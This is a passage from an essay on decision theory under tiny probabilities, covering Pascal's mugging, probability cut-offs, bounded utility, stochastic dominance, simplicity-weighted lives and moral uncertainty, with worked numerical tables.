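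Whatever its justification, a cut-off makes an agent with linear value respond very badly to evidence. Suppose the agent ignores every probability below 10^-15. The last two columns show what the mugger's promise of a googolplex lives is worth, in lives:

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Probability that the mugger is honest | Linear value with the cut-off | Bounded utility, K = 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
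| 1 | 10^-20 | 0 | 10^-10 |
| 10^4 | 10^-16 | 0 | 10^-6 |
| 10^6 | 10^-14 | 10^(10^100 − 14) | 0.0001 |
| 10^12 | 10^-8 | 10^(10^100 − 8) | 100 |

An agent that ignores probabilities below a cut-off gives no weight to the offer alone. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million, which is about 20 bits and less than a stranger provides by telling you his name, can raise the probability above the cut-off, and the offer then outweighs everything else. A slight increase in probability at the cut-off takes the agent from refusing to spend a cent on the offer to giving up all it owns.

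Milder jumps occur in ordinary charitable giving. Francis reports Kosonen's estimates that $10,000 spent on detecting asteroids reduces the chance of human extinction this century by 1 in 33,000 trillion, and that the same sum spent on preventing pandemics reduces it by 1 in 50 trillion. An agent with this cut-off would value the pandemic work in full but consider the asteroid work worthless.

One commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* considered phasing small probabilities out gradually, but realized this wouldn't help. A bad enough disaster still goes from being ignored to dominating the decision as soon as it counts at all, and phasing only makes this happen at a lower probability. The commenter concluded, "I fear we really do need something like bounded utility".

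Combining a cut-off with a bound limits the jump. When the probability passes 10^-15, the offer's value rises from zero to at most 10^-15 × K. The cut-off also lets the agent refuse the bare offer without a low K. With K at 10^80, it can refuse the mugger and still accept a one in 10,000 risk for a future of 10^80 centuries of life instead of 10^79. No bounded agent could do both without a cut-off. But once the mugger's story reached a probability of 10^-14, this agent would value his promise at 10^66 lives. A lower K would shrink the jump but make the agent timid again.

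### Whether evidence can cross the cut-off

In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes a cut-off that would avoid the jump. The cut-off is the probability that the agent's own reasoning or perception has failed, which might be 10^-10 for a well-designed AI system. Razdan argues that evidence can never raise a hypothesis from below the cut-off to above it, because a malfunction will always explain the evidence better.

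This is not true in general. A malfunction could produce countless different experiences, so any particular one is improbable given a malfunction. Someone who shuffles a deck of cards and looks through it rightly believes the order they see, even though its prior probability was about 10^-68, far lower than that of a malfunction. In the mugger's case, suppose a malfunction has a probability of 10^-10 and one in a hundred malfunctions would make the agent see the sky open. If a genuine Matrix Lord always opens it, the likelihood ratio is 10^12, as in the standing example. The probability of the mugger's story then rises from 10^-20 to 10^-8, a hundred times Razdan's cut-off, so an agent that still ignored the story would repeat the Muggle's mistake.

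Razdan recommends a bound as an optional second defence but rejects it as a requirement of rationality. An AI that values every additional paperclip as much as the last one need not be irrational. That seems right, but such an agent would need some other protection when evidence raises an offer's probability above the cut-off.

### How the agent divides up the possibilities

A cut-off has a further problem, even when the stakes aren't large. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on how specifically the agent describes it, and nothing in the proposal determines how specific the agent should be. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* imagines that an unhealthy diet adds a one in a million risk of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers the diseases one at a time might ignore them all, but if the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance of getting at least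 one. Francis gives the example of extinction, which is extremely improbable if one specifies an asteroid on 4 January 2055, but much more probable if one considers any pandemic this century.

Kosonen also discusses Tail Discounting, under which the agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end. The names of the outcomes then make no difference, but the jump remains. If the agent ignores the best 10^-15 and the mugger's story has a probability of 10^-14, nine tenths of that probability still counts, which is more than enough to make an agent with linear value pay.

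People who ignore their own small chances of making a difference can also fail as a group. Francis describes an asteroid heading for Earth and many defences, each with a small cost and a very low chance of working. Suppose there are 100,000 interceptors, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. Nobody using Buffon's threshold would launch one, although launching all of them would stop the asteroid more than 99% of the time. Kosonen replies that people plausibly ought to consider the group's chance of success. A commenter on the summary objects that a utilitarian should compare the available options, and nobody can choose what everyone else does.

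Independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory, requires that if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided the alternative is the same in both cases. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that ignoring small probabilities violates this axiom and exposes the agent to exploitation. As a simple illustration, suppose the agent with linear value and a cut-off of 10^-15 will meet the mugger only if a wheel with 100 slots stops at 7, and will then give his story a probability of 10^-14. Before the spin, its chance of saving anyone is 10^-16, which it ignores. It still counts the 1 in 100 chance of losing $5, so it pays a broker a cent to lock up the $5. If the wheel stops at 7, the probability rises to 10^-14, above the cut-off, and the agent will pay the broker nearly everything it has to get the $5 back, having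 now paid twice for the choice it had at the start.

Some philosophers avoid a numerical threshold. Kosonen describes a view on which agents first rule out everything they know to be false, and then maximise expected utility. If you know the mugger is lying, his promise counts for nothing. But after seeing the torn sky, you could no longer know that he is lying, long before his story became likely, and the full googolplex lives would then enter the calculation. An agent with linear value would face the same jump whenever it stopped knowing that he was lying.

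### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney replaces expected utility with the weaker test of stochastic dominance, which compares options only by their chances of reaching each level of value. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The first ticket pays more if the coin lands heads, but the second still dominates it because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. On Tarsney's theory, an agent may choose any option that no other option dominates.

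By itself, this test allows far too much. It would let an agent prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney's main result is that the test becomes much stricter when the agent is uncertain how much value there is in the rest of the world.

Suppose an act has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. For any level x of the world's total value, the act can lift the total to x only if the rest of the world falls short of x by no more than two lives, and can drop the total below x only if the rest exceeds x by less than one life. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the act raises the chance of reaching x unless some totals are much more probable than others close by. If the act raises that chance at every level, it dominates doing nothing. It does so when the uncertainty about the rest of the world is wide enough and the probabilities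 of extreme totals shrink no faster than exponentially.

Tarsney illustrates how strict the test becomes with a Laplace distribution that has 95% of its probability within 500 lives of the centre. In the example, an act has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. It has positive expected value if the chance of saving two lives is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the act could save 2,000 lives instead of two, the thresholds are 0.025% and 0.3%, so dominance requires a probability twelve times as high as positive expected value does.

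The test again allows the agent much freedom with extreme long shots. A chance p of an enormous prize raises the probability of reaching any level by at most p. Saving one life for certain raises the probability of reaching a typical level by roughly one over the width of the agent's uncertainty. Tarsney considers 10^9 lives a conservative estimate of that width. On this estimate, no prize with a probability much below one in a billion can dominate saving one life for certain.

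This works much like a bound. If the uncertainty has a Laplace distribution with scale S, the agent must give up about p × S lives for a chance p of an enormous prize. In Tarsney's example, S is 1,000, the prize is infinite and its probability is 1%, and the corresponding amount is slightly above 10. With S at 10^10 lives, the agent must give up as much as 10^-10 of a life for the bare offer and 100 lives for the one backed by evidence, the same as the bounded agent with K at 10^10.

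Unlike the bounded agent, Tarsney's agent may also pay more than the minimum, so his theory can't explain why handing the mugger everything would be a mistake. The same freedom helps when good evidence supports the stakes. Given a choice between 10^11 lives for certain and a 99.99% chance of a googolplex of lives, the bounded agent with K at 10^10 had to take the certain lives. Tarsney's agent may choose either when S is 10^10, and must choose the chance of a googolplex once S exceeds about 1.1 × 10^10.

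How much the agent must pay also depends on the size of the universe. Tarsney notes that the whole universe must be many times larger than the part we can observe, and that cosmologists know of no upper limit on its size. If S is above 10^17 lives, the agent must pay $5 for the bare offer. Tarsney accepts this kind of result. He thinks that if some gambles that look absurd turn out to be dominant, we have found a surprisingly strong argument for taking them.

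This result applies to bounded agents too, because any agent that maximises the expectation of a utility function that rises with total value also obeys stochastic dominance. This helps in everyday choices, where wide uncertainty makes the bounded agent choose almost as if it had linear value. But suppose an agent has a ceiling, a floor and K at 10^10, and its uncertainty is centred on zero with S at 10^20. The rest of the world almost certainly already puts its utility close to the ceiling or the floor, where one more life adds practically nothing. The mugger's promise, if kept, would lift it to the ceiling from wherever it was. The agent would therefore pay up to about one life, or $5,000, for the bare offer, so a low K no longer protects it.

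### Foreseeing what inquiry would show

Tarsney defends the role of background uncertainty with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe. He can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500. Tarsney thinks either choice is reasonable. In a second version, a magic box will later add or subtract a random number of years, typically in the thousands. The gamble now dominates, because it gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any total he might hope for. Tarsney concludes that Methuselah must take it.

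But suppose Methuselah could look inside the box before choosing. Whatever number he saw, the gamble would no longer dominate, so he could reasonably choose the 100 years. He therefore has to gamble only because he hasn't looked, even though he knows in advance that looking would remove the requirement. Wilkinson's Indology objection has the same structure, with the unknown history of the Indus Valley in place of the box.

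The principle behind it is Negative Reflection. If one option isn't better than another given any possible answer to some question, it isn't better overall. In Kosonen's example, an umbrella is useful in rain and makes no difference in sunshine. You wouldn't prefer to leave it at home in either kind of weather, so it would be odd to prefer that when you don't know the weather.

The objection applies to theories, including Tarsney's, that satisfy stochastic dominance, give no weight to known background facts and still allow the agent to refuse long shots. Tail Discounting with linear value is also vulnerable. It gives no weight to a remote prize when the background is known, but if the background is uncertain over a wide enough range, the prize is no longer in the extreme tail and the agent may prefer the gamble.

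An agent whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor avoids the Indology objection. Its expected utility for an option is an average over the possible answers, so an option that isn't better given any of those answers can't be better overall. But the agent is vulnerable to the Egyptology objection. Reckless agents can't raise the Indology objection themselves because, as Kosonen points out, anyone who accepts both stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection has to reject recklessness.

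### Weighting lives by simplicity

A bound can also follow from the way an agent weighs individual lives. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests rating each person's happiness at each moment from −1 to +1 and taking a weighted sum, with weights that shrink exponentially as the description of the person and moment gets longer. "Me, now" has a very short description, and "my wife, an hour from now" has one only slightly longer. Picking out one person among 3^^^3 usually takes so many bits that that person's weight is about 1/3^^^3.

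If each additional bit halves the weight, a suitable way of encoding the descriptions keeps the total weight at or below 1, just as with a complexity prior. Suppose the mugger's world takes as many bits to describe as ours, and picking out one of the 10^11 people who have lived here takes another 37 bits. Everyone in the mugger's world together then counts for at most 2^37 (about 10^11) times as much as one person here. The bare offer is worth at most 10^-9 of a life, so the agent refuses it. After the sky opens, the offer is worth up to 1,000 lives, and the agent accepts.

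This version of a bound has two advantages over a curve applied to the total. The worth of saving someone doesn't depend on how many other people exist, so the agent doesn't need to study ancient Egypt to work it out. Value is also a weighted sum of how things go for each individual, the form Harsanyi's theorem requires, so the agent can avoid the conflict over Alice's prospects.

However, the agent no longer treats people as equals. Another commenter asks why a man's wife should get much more weight than the girl next to him on a bus, if the weights don't simply record his preferences. The weights can also be bizarre. In a future of 10^80 people numbered in order of birth, it takes about 266 bits to specify a typical person's number. But the last person's number, 10^80, can be specified in perhaps 30 bits, so that person would count about 10^71 times as much as most others.

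The weighting does not remove timidity either. As a population grows, its new members generally need longer descriptions and get smaller weights. A future of 10^80 people is therefore worth barely more than a future of 10^79, even if the agent is certain that both are possible.

### Counting only the difference an act makes

A commenter on *introduction to expected value fanaticism* suggests ignoring everything the agent's choice doesn't affect and applying a bounded function to the differences that remain. With K at 10^10, the bare offer is still worth 10^-10 of a life and the evidenced offer 100 lives. In the distant broadcasts case, the agent ignores the 200 billion happy people and chooses the medical treatment over the radiation shield.

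An agent that values differences is still timid about a single large choice, and it is easier to exploit over a series of choices. Suppose the mugger is either honest about everything or a fraud. The sky opens, the agent pays, and the mugger comes back with the same offer. An agent that values the total has almost no reason to pay him again, but one that values differences starts from zero at each visit, so the second payment is again worth 100 lives. The mugger can collect up to half a million dollars each time, until the agent runs out of money.

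The commenter acknowledges that this approach might seem ad hoc and that it violates stochastic dominance. To see how, take three equally likely states of the world and an agent whose function has both a ceiling and a floor:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved if the agent does nothing | 0 | 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Lives saved if it acts | 2 × 10^11 + 1 | 0 | 10^11 |
| Difference | 2 × 10^11 + 1 | −10^11 | −10^11 |

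Acting gives the same chances as doing nothing of saving nobody and of saving 10^11 people, and it saves one more life in the best case. But with K at 10^10, the agent counts the gain in state 1 as about 10^10 lives and the loss in each of the other two states as about the same. The two losses together outweigh the gain, so the agent does nothing.

Comparing options directly with one another, without treating inaction as the baseline, avoids the effects of background value but leads to circular preferences, which violate transitivity. If the table omits the extra life and includes a third option that saves 10^11, 2 × 10^11 and 0 people in the three states, the agent prefers doing nothing to acting, acting to the third option, and the third option to doing nothing.

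### Uncertainty about the bound itself

An agent that adopts a bound may still suspect that linear value is correct. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that any such suspicion will determine what the agent does. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that K is 10^10, gives linear value the other 1%, and values the first life equally on both views. The bare offer is then worth 10^(10^100 − 22) lives on average, and the agent's 99% confidence in the bound makes no practical difference. The post concedes that this conclusion might look suspicious, since people adopt bounds so that they can ignore low risks.

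In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) identifies the same problem in Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness, which treats moral uncertainty the way expected value theory treats uncertainty about facts. The agent could avoid the problem by putting the same cap on every moral theory's contribution to its decision. But then no argument for linear value, however convincing, could make a googolplex lives matter more to it than the cap allows.
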